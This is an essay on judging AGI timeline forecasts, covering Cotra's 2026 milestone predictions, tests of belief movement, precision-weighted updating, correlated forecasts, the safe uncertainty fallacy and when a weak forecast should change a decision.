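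If two people disagree about AGI, we should therefore ask where their near-term predictions differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI surpasses all human experts before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. For 2027, Erdil predicts AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much, so if both of these predictions come true, that will be little evidence for one man's forecast over the other's.

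But Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027. Suppose he gives it 50% and Erdil gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in Erdil's favor. If it does, the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, in Kokotajlo's favor.

### Evidence about one step

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led Lifland and colleagues to forecast a 35% to 65% chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" (AI better than the best human experts at virtually every task) before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people with long timelines mostly doubt a step METR did not study. They can accept that AI will automate AI research and still think that progress in other fields will stall for lack of data.

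Tadepalli is right about the main dispute, but a skeptic should still move a little. We can calculate a forecast by multiplying the chance that AI automates its own research by the chance that expert-beating AI then follows in time. Suppose METR's evidence raises the first chance from 20% to 60%. Someone who puts the second at 70% should move from 14% to 42%, and someone who puts it at 10% should move from 2% to 6%. Both forecasts triple, but the disagreement about the second step does not change.

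Tadepalli also doubts that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments, and the extra computation alone would speed up progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Asked a similar question, OpenAI's researchers would typically give up 40% of their team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. If extra computation explains the acceleration nearly as well as automation does, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

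### Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task that she thought about 80% likely and a harder one that she thought about 20% likely. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | About 80% likely | August | About 20% likely | August |
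|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | not yet |
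| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

The outcome of the mathematics paper prediction is ambiguous. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write it up. Cotra considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". Overall, she felt milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

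A simple count gives a smaller lead. She expected about five of the ten to come true by December 31. With 60% of the time gone, three or four had, compared with three at an even rate. AI keeps improving, so she could reasonably have expected more of them to come late in the year, which would put three or four further ahead of her forecast. But ten tasks are too few to distinguish "40% faster" from "on schedule".

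In January, Planned Obsolescence also gave Cotra's probabilities for more extreme events by the end of 2026: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that beats the top human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. In August she wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" these probabilities just because the easier milestones had come early.

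One of her reasons was that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. Her results support this. AI easily solved the olympiad problem, which has a definite answer, but was nowhere near handling the wedding, which requires months of judgment and negotiation. The likelihood-ratio principle applies again here, because quick progress on well-specified tasks is likely whether or not AI is about to take over research. Still, she knew in January that the tasks were easy to specify and could have allowed for it then, so some of the surprise is still evidence of faster progress in general.

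Her other reason seems weaker to me. People she respected had told her in January that she was probably somewhat too bullish. If she had since come to agree with them, good news might only have brought her back to her original numbers. But the same news should also make her trust their advice less, because anyone who expected slower progress than she did was further from the truth.

Adjusting the forecast only for faster progress would have raised it slightly. If the 10% chance of automated research was spread evenly over the year and everything moved 1.4 times as fast, it would become about 14%. The approaching deadline matters more. With 40% of the time left and no automation yet, an even spread would leave only about 4%, so anyone who still said 10% in August would have more than doubled their estimate of the chance per month.

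A forecaster at Redwood Research did raise a long-range probability after early results, from about 15% to just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. This multiplies the odds by about 2.4. To justify this, the evidence would have to be about 2.4 times as likely if automation is coming by then as if it isn't. Much of the evidence concerned very large software tasks that are easy to check, so Cotra's first reason applies here too. The forecaster also described these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

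Cotra's forecast of time horizons shows the risk of moving too far. In January she forecast 24 hours. Within weeks she concluded from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that this was much too low, and she guessed more than 100 hours on Planned Obsolescence. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is 1.7 times her first number and less than half of her second. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then and the year isn't over. But the Opus 4.6 estimate was very imprecise, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

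Cotra's predictions run until December 31, so it is too early for a final score. In November, she concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). That evidence bears on automated research far more directly than a game of Pokémon does.

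### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Some faults in a set of forecasts are visible before anything resolves. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Readers could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but Carlini (2025) found their ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

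To carry out the check, we count how many people's ranges include each possible answer. The highest count is the most people who can be right. If two people's 90% ranges don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. Well-calibrated people are each wrong one time in ten, so two of them should give non-overlapping ranges at most one time in five.

One question isn't enough to show that the readers were overconfident, but Carlini saw the same pattern on all the questions. He also suspected that some answers were already wrong when readers gave them, because their ranges stopped below the top half of contestants and an existing model could probably do better. But even if the readers' ranges had agreed, that would not have shown that they knew much, since they could all have given the same narrow range and been wrong.

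### Forecasts that move too much

We can also examine how one person's probability changes over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. For a sequence of probabilities p₀, p₁, …, p_T that an event will happen, these are

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. When she revises p to q, the movement minus the reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). Her possible new probabilities average to her present one, as we saw with Lindley's theorem, so this difference averages to zero.

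Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and repeatedly moves up to 0.6 and back. Each change adds 0.01 to her movement, so after 13 round trips she has moved by 0.26 and is exactly as uncertain as when she began. That is already more than the 0.25 a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 expects to move in total, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the question resolves.

One such record is weak evidence against her, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. If each change added 0.01, she would need 131 changes to reach 1.31. The test works better on many forecasts at once. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded uncertainty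 reduction by 20%. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal.

Most public forecasts of AGI are dates, which are harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. To judge a forecaster's sequence, we also need to know how uncertain she was. If she is rational, the expected squared movement of her mean date equals the expected fall in the variance of her forecast.

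In the AI Futures Project's updates, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027. If we treat the medians as means, the squared changes add up to about 2.4 years². If his initial standard deviation was five years, his variance was 25 years², and this much movement is unremarkable. If it was 1.5 years, his variance was 2.25 years², and he has already moved more than he should have expected to before the event. The comparison also requires the milestone's definition to stay fixed. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

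A probability with a fixed deadline avoids the problem of the missing variance. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo gave a 25% probability of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027, then lowered it to 23%. In November, he and his co-authors gave figures between 35% and 65%. If his was 65%, the squared changes in his forecast add up to 0.177, just under the 0.1875 that a rational forecaster starting at 25% expects by the time the question resolves. His uncertainty has risen, but this is no sign of bad reasoning, because a rational forecaster at 23% can reach 65% up to 35% of the time.

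Three numbers are far too few to judge the forecasts by. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. That would take about 12 resolved questions that started at 50%, or about 33 that started at 10%. AI forecasters could produce such a record within a few years by publishing probabilities for the same dated milestones every quarter. The test would still miss some faults. Other tests are better at detecting drift in one direction, which is relevant because Tadepalli calls recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

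### Long-range forecasts in other fields

If people can forecast other subjects decades ahead, we have some reason to take long-range AI forecasts seriously. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence that they can and found very little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast, for example, was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", with no criteria for what would count. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. But forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no baseline to show whether a forecast had been difficult. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned to fill the gap had some of the same problems.

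Better evidence came from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which did not resolve until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored two sets of them. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about borders and secession. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

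This table compares the average Brier scores (lower is better) with a baseline that always states the overall frequency of change:

| Subject | Group | Brier score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

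The baseline is demanding, since nobody in 1997 could have known how often change would occur. Specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons, and they weren't just raising false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each additional year.

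The nuclear specialists' forecasts were also more consistent across the three periods. If the yearly risk is a constant f, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Most people raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened, and the specialists came closest to the formula. This is a small piece of evidence that consistency, which we can check before the forecasts resolve, is associated with accuracy.

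Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. The samples were small, participants spent about a minute on each country, and they could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly, during what they call "a placid period of history". AI progress is much harder to forecast because it changes faster and the period is less placid. Forecasting systems may eventually supply more data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that we still need to learn how its performance declines on less traditional ones.

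The 1997 participants also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. None had been used by 2022, which favors the specialists by a ratio of only about 1.09 (0.89/0.82). In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was practically unrelated to views about 2100, so it gave readers little help in choosing between those views. The 1997 groups barely differed on the risk over a century, which the specialists put at 40% and the others at 42%.

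## How much weight to give an imperfect forecast

Alexander recommends "small updates" from imperfect forecasts but doesn't say how small. A reader can calculate the size if she knows how sure she is of her own predicted date and how far off the forecasting method usually is. People who disagree about how much weight to give an AGI forecast mostly disagree about how far off its method usually is.

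### Weighting by precision

Suppose a reader expects AGI around 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, which we can call her spread. She then reads a forecast of 2050. If her beliefs and the method's errors both follow bell curves, and the method's errors are unrelated to her own, Bayes' rule gives the forecast a weight of

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is her spread and τ is the method's typical error. Her date moves by w times the gap, and her spread shrinks to σ√(1 − w). Statisticians call one divided by the square of the spread the precision, and this rule weights each date by its precision.

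| Typical error of the method | Weight | New date | New spread | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 2052 | 9 years | 1.16 bits |
| 20 years | 50% | 2055 | 14 years | 0.50 bits |
| 40 years | 20% | 2058 | 18 years | 0.16 bits |
| 60 years | 10% | 2059 | 19 years | 0.08 bits |

The larger errors in the table are not far-fetched. I. J. Good's 1959 guess of 20 years has already missed by 47 years.

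Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He wrote that even an unbiased estimate has to be combined with a prior, and that the rougher the estimate is, the less it should count. He was responding to some donors who multiplied several rough guesses to estimate how much good a charity did, then took the result at face value as long as it seemed equally likely to be too high or too low. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics.

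Karnofsky's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. Its formula in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, while one with a hundred scored 4.88.

The essay also considers estimates whose error grows with the size of the claim. Our reader, whose own estimate is 2060, should move it ten years toward a forecast that is 20 years away and has a 20-year error, but only two years toward one that is 200 years away and has a 200-year error.

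### What the formula leaves out

In the comments under the GiveWell essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting for a prior but objected that priors are not always bell curves. For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current methods will produce AGI around 2040 or that they will fail and AGI will take until about 2080. Her average is 2060 and her spread is 20 years, as before. A forecast of 2050 with a 20-year error makes 2040 about 2.7 times as likely as 2080. Her average moves to 2051, instead of the 2055 she would get with a bell curve, and her spread falls only to 18 years.

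The result also depends heavily on how wide the prior is, and Karnofsky admitted that the choice of width is hard to justify. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten extra reviews, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Another commenter, David Barry, used a published estimate that one kind of charity could save a life for about $100 to work out how much a typical charity of that kind would need to save one. He got $4,500 if he assumed that most charities' cost-effectiveness varied ten-thousandfold, and $260 if he assumed tenfold.

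Alexander's advice has the same problem. He describes readers who start in near-total uncertainty and make small updates, but by this formula, the less a reader knows, the more weight she should give to any forecast. If her spread were 40 years instead of 20, she should give a forecast with a 20-year error a weight of 80% instead of 50%. The forecast's typical error would have to be 120 years to justify a weight of only 10%. So a small update makes sense only for someone who already knows a fair amount or who thinks the method is very poor. Karnofsky thought people usually do know a fair amount, and he rejected the argument that a weak prior lets us take rough estimates almost literally.

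He also doubted that anyone could usually do the calculation explicitly. His intuition drew on more information than he could list, and he thought a formula restricted to what he could justify would often be less accurate. He admitted that intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. The formula is still useful for checking intuition. For example, someone who moves her estimate from 2060 to 2055 after reading a forecast of 2050 is treating the method as at least as accurate as her own judgment.

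The weight a forecast deserves also depends on how it reached the reader. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution to the optimizer's curse. The curse is that the best-looking of many rough estimates tends to be too optimistic. A similar bias arises when only the most startling forecasts get attention. Among ten independent forecasts with 20-year errors, the earliest will be about 31 years too early on average.

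### One forecast, two readers

If AGI arrives in 2032, whether a forecast of 2050 helped depends on what its reader already expected. The table compares two people who correctly weighted a forecast with a 20-year error. The one who expected AGI in 2035 has a narrower spread because she can't give much probability to years that have already passed.

| Expected date and spread | After reading "2050" | Miss, before and after | Change in log score |
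|---|---|---|---|
| 2080, 20 years | 2065, 14 years | 48 years, then 33 | +0.73 bits |
| 2035, 10 years | 2038, 9 years | 3 years, then 6 | −0.10 bits |

The forecast misled the reader who expected 2035, although she made no mistake and had good reason to expect a gain. Her confidence in her own date kept the loss small. Similarly, Cotra's report could have improved some people's views and worsened others'. If AGI comes soon, Cotra's date would have pulled the superforecasters, whose inputs implied a median around 2090, in the right direction and Yudkowsky in the wrong one.

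Yudkowsky declined to name years, which he considers a harmful habit, so in 2022 Alexander wondered on Astral Codex Ten whether to update towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". A forecast of "early" can justify an update even without a date. The reader whose estimate is 2060 gives AGI a 31% chance of arriving before 2050. If she thinks Yudkowsky is one and a half times as likely to say "early" if AGI will arrive before then as if it won't, she should raise that chance to 40%.

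### When the whole argument may be wrong

The precision formula assumes that a forecast is scattered around the truth. But an argument can also be so flawed that its conclusion has no connection with the truth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this case. If A means that the argument for a forecast is sound, the probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

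Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

For AGI, take a skeptical argument that gives a 1% chance of arrival before 2040. A reader thinks it has a 20% chance of being unsound, and without it she would say 40%. She should then say

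0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%

If an argument gave a probability of 95%, the same doubts would lower it to 84%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones.

One way to estimate the chance that an argument is sound is to multiply the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory omitted heating from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculations can also be wrong, even when lives depend on them. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1% to 2% of doses are incorrect.

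For biological anchors, the theory might be that computation drives AI's abilities, and the model might be that the brain is a guide to how much computation AGI needs. Someone who gave the theory and the model each a 70% chance of being correct, and the calculations a 95% chance, would give the argument a 47% chance of being sound.

Suppose the reader at 2060 gives even odds that the argument for 2050 is sound, and thinks a sound argument would typically be off by ten years. If the argument is sound, she should believe 2052 with a spread of 9 years. Otherwise she should keep 2060 with a spread of 20. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 2056 and a spread of 16 years. If she ignored the chance that the argument is unsound, her spread would be 9 years instead of 16.

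Mixing a forecast with a baseline also limits the damage if the forecast is bad. If a reader gives the baseline a share b of her probability, her score cannot fall more than log₂(1/b) bits below the baseline's, which is one bit if the shares are equal. By mixing in equal probabilities for every bin, the Freshman Apprentice could have limited his worst score on the fish pond to −6 instead of −15.

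GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to combining every doubt into a single probability and then acting on it. A well-grounded estimate and a dubious one can give the same probability, yet people seem right to hesitate more before acting on the dubious one. At the least, they should revise the two differently when new evidence arrives. One good test could change someone's mind about a doubtful argument, while one more toss shouldn't change their mind about a coin they have already tested a thousand times.

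Adding a second argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong, if it would fail for different reasons than the first. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, the physics that would let them lose their electric charge probably fails too, and only uncharged black holes would be dangerous. If they lose their charge anyway, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

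### Forecasts that share inputs

Several forecasts of AGI may not offer the same kind of protection, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) illustrates. Three analysts predict that a firm will default. One has read its accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts give different arguments but took them all from one credit-rating report. The second group also casts three votes, but it has only one source of evidence.

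Bara tested this with AI agents that wrote reports on synthetic documents. When the number of reports on a single piece of evidence rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated the reports as independent became badly overconfident, and the share of its ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Bara also proves that, in general, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether they are independent, because separate evidence can produce identical reports and a single source can produce very different ones.

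Suppose the reader's own estimate is 2060, and she sees forecasts of 2050 with a typical error of 40 years each. One forecast moves her estimate to 2058, and four with independent errors move it to 2055. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, four move her estimate only to the middle of 2057, and a thousand more would move it only about two months further. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind on how much correlated forecasts can add.

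In 2022, Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Metaculus and her report both had a median of 2052, and a survey of AI experts gave 2062. An optimist might compare this agreement to the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, which all reach the same result. But Alexander also found it easy to get exactly 2052 from a made-up forecast. He imagined a Victorian who expects spaceships once ships are as big as the moon, and adjusted the numbers so that extrapolating the growth of ocean liners gave that date.

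The expert survey came before Cotra's report, so the experts can't have copied her, but the Metaculus forecasters may have read it. Her anchors differ in how much computation they require, but they are not independent estimates of the date, because they share trends in spending and prices and make similar assumptions about algorithms. An error in a shared trend shifts them all in the same direction. Davidson's model kept her basic comparison and also underestimated growth. AI 2027's first method and titotal's alternative curves all start from METR's time horizons.

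Forecasts that share a source can still add information. Crox used Davidson's model with new data, and Bara finds that repeated readings of one source add information up to a limit. A reader can check how many of the forecasts depend on a given input, such as the growth of effective compute, by changing it and counting how many forecasts change.

Learning the right weights from past results would be far harder. Ten forecasters who each answer "short" or "long" can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, and we would need to know how often each pattern occurs when AGI is near and when it is far. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of resolved cases required grows exponentially with the number of forecasters if their evidence can be correlated in arbitrary ways, but need not grow as forecasters are added if their evidence is independent.

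### From no weight to a lot

Yudkowsky gives forecasts like Cotra's no weight, which amounts to treating their typical error as infinite. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he calls comparisons with evolution's computation thinking that "fails to bind upon reality". He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this law was exactly true, we couldn't say when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. He writes that "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you", so he doesn't think it would help to estimate that minimum by several methods and combine the results.

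A weight of exactly zero is hard to justify, though. Suppose the reader whose estimate is 2060 is 80% sure that Yudkowsky is right, but sees a 20% chance that the method has a typical error of 20 years. She should still move her estimate about a fifth of the way to 2055, which makes it 2059. Yudkowsky's warning that readers will be too impressed by a long report seems a better reason to ignore the report, since few people can read 169 pages and then change their estimate by only one year.

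Gregory Lewis, who took part in the online debate about AI 2027, would give its timelines model a little weight. He read titotal's critique as advice to use a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and to give this one a very small share. The model gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. If the other models averaged 10% and AI 2027's had a tenth of the weight, the combined forecast would be 14%. Combining models makes the reader less dependent on any one of them, but somebody still has to choose which to include, and Frigg and colleagues doubt that anyone can do that without being arbitrary.

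Alexander's "small updates" still give such models real influence. In 2022, he gave two reasons on Astral Codex Ten not to ignore Cotra's report. The first was that the efficiencies of natural and human designs, such as photosynthesis and solar panels, usually differ by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The second was the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that researchers tend to find suitable methods once they have enough computation.

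Chess offers some support for Shulman's argument. Paul Christiano compared a program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. With modern algorithms, the winner could have won with about one-fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. But Christiano added that the comparison is very different if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old programs could hardly use the extra computation.

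Karnofsky wanted to use Cotra's model as a tool for analysis, not as "the way to get my probability distribution". A reader can use the model this way and give its forecast almost any weight, since they can learn which inputs matter most without moving their own estimate towards its date.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their "least bad" model substantial weight and challenged critics to produce a better one. Lifland relied on it more than on any other model, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to 2028, largely because of it. One critic replied that being the best of a bad group doesn't make a model good. Another pointed to the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and argued that people would have been better off with no model.

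The critics are right that a model doesn't earn more weight by being the best available, because the precision formula doesn't include a method's rank. If the available models have typical errors of 60, 80 and 100 years, a reader whose own spread is 20 years should still give the best one only 10% of the weight. But the weight also depends on how accurate the reader's own judgment is. Someone who rejects a model and relies on intuition should ask how far that intuition usually misses. If it also misses by 60 years, the model should get half the weight.

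AI 2027's forecasters chose many of their model's inputs by judgment. One reader wrote that the only evidence he took from the forecast was that well-informed people had these intuitions. That seems sensible, because the model's output depends on the forecasters' judgment, and treating the two as separate evidence would count that judgment twice.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander thinks the exact weight matters less than avoiding the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to infer from "nobody can predict this" that "it will be fine". He coined the term on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that extinction through AI is only one of many imaginable futures. "All the possibilities are distant", he wrote, so society should go ahead with AI.

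A reader who gives a forecast no weight keeps her prior, so it would be a version of the fallacy to conclude that AGI must be far off because Cotra's forecast is unreliable. Our reader, whose own forecast is 2060, would keep a 16% chance of AGI before 2040 and a 16% chance of AGI after 2080. If she accepted the forecast of 2050 with its 20-year error, these would become 14% and 4%. Rejecting the forecast therefore leaves her with higher probabilities for both early and late dates than accepting it would, even though the forecast was earlier than her own.

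Alexander could not tell which serious argument Cowen had in mind, so he answered three possible ones. The first is that very few things have ever threatened humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless somebody has strong evidence that it will. Alexander objects that the answer depends on what we compare AI to. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species succeeded another, and each time the earlier one died out. People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

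A forecaster can also change the result by choosing a different start date. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 70 years since AI research began in 1956, gives about a 16% chance of AGI by 2040. If we start counting in 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance is 48%.

The second argument is that with a hundred possible outcomes, each must have about a 1% chance. Alexander imagines a vast alien starship approaching Earth. Listing dozens of harmless explanations for it wouldn't make us any safer. The third argument is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves otherwise. He compares this to early claims that there was "no evidence" of the coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

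His own rule is to say 50% when totally uncertain, but this does not work for dates. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2060 must be sure that it won't arrive in between. So a reader has to work out a prior whether or not she uses anyone's forecast.

Cowen makes a fair point that long chains of argument can give people an illusion of predictability. That is a reason to assume a larger error for all such arguments, including those for a safe or distant arrival.

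### What one test can change

Suppose a reader thinks a method's typical error is equally likely to be 20 or 60 years, and one of its past forecasts turns out to be exactly right. That result is three times as likely with the smaller error, because a bell curve a third as wide is three times as high in the middle. It therefore raises the probability of the smaller error only from 50% to 75%. If the reader's own estimate is 2060 and the method's next forecast is 2050, the earlier success changes her revised estimate by only about nine months.

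She can learn much more from a failure. A miss of 31 years would leave her opinion of the method unchanged, but a miss of 100 years would practically rule out the smaller error.

If AGI arrives in 2032, Cotra's median forecast will have been off by 20 years. That miss would favor a typical error of 20 years over one of 60 by nearly 2 to 1, so someone who had expected very little from her method should trust it more. It would also favor a typical error of 20 years over one of 5 by about 450 to 1, so someone who had been choosing between those two should abandon the smaller figure.

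One miss is also weak evidence of a method's bias. Suppose the reader suspects a bias of about eight years in either direction, on top of random errors of 20 years. If a forecast turns out to be 20 years too late, she should make the method's next date less than three years earlier. BeerAdvocate has the same problem when a beer has only one review.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a method also predicts smaller, more common events correctly, since these allow many tests. Ten independent forecasts that each missed by 20 years would favor a typical error of 20 years over one of 60 years by about 700 to 1. For AGI forecasts, this mostly means testing the inputs.

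Testing a forecast's inputs can show that its assumed error is too small. The error in Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress moved her date by about 14 years on its own, if the measured growth rate is right. A reader would need a good reason to assume a smaller error for the next model of this kind, especially since its estimate of the computation required is still untested. Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. Anyone who expected them to cancel out would have assumed too small an error.

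When an input passes its test, the reader can be more confident in that part of the model but learns little about whether the theory is sound. Moravec's projection of computing speed also passed such a test.

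## When a weak forecast should change a decision

A forecast can deserve some weight and still not change a decision. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over her kind of work within five years. She reads a forecast of 40%, gives it a weight of one tenth, and moves to 13%. If she chose the weight well, she is now slightly better informed, but whether she should act differently depends on her options.

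### A change of three points

Say she can retrain now for $10,000. If she carries on instead and AI takes over her work, she will lose $50,000 of income. These are her costs:

| | AI takes over | AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Carry on | $50,000 | $0 |

Carrying on has an expected cost of $5,000 if the chance of a $50,000 loss is 10%, and $6,500 if it is 13%. Both are well below the $10,000 cost of retraining, so she should carry on either way. Retraining makes sense only if the chance is above 20%, which is $10,000 divided by $50,000.

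Now suppose she would lose $80,000. The threshold drops to 12.5%. Carrying on has an expected cost of $8,000 at 10% and $10,400 at 13%, so the same small update means she should retrain. But by her new estimate, switching saves her only $400 on average. Near a threshold the two options are almost equally good, so a small update can reverse a decision without improving it much.

If the forecast was as likely to lower her probability to 7% as to raise it, its expected value before she read it was $200, half of $400. The expected value would have been $1,200 if she had started exactly at the 12.5% threshold, and it was zero in the first example.

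De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a precise version of the condition discussed with Good's theorem. Information has value only if it might change a person's beliefs enough that some choice that is now best no longer is. In one of their examples, a person has three serious options, and the middle one is best at every probability from one third to four fifths. Someone who starts at one half could learn a great deal and still have no reason to choose differently, as long as their probability stayed in that range.

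Decisions about amounts, such as how much to save each month, often have no threshold, so even small updates change them. But the benefit grows roughly with the square of the change in belief, so a change of three percentage points gives about a hundredth of the benefit of a change of thirty.

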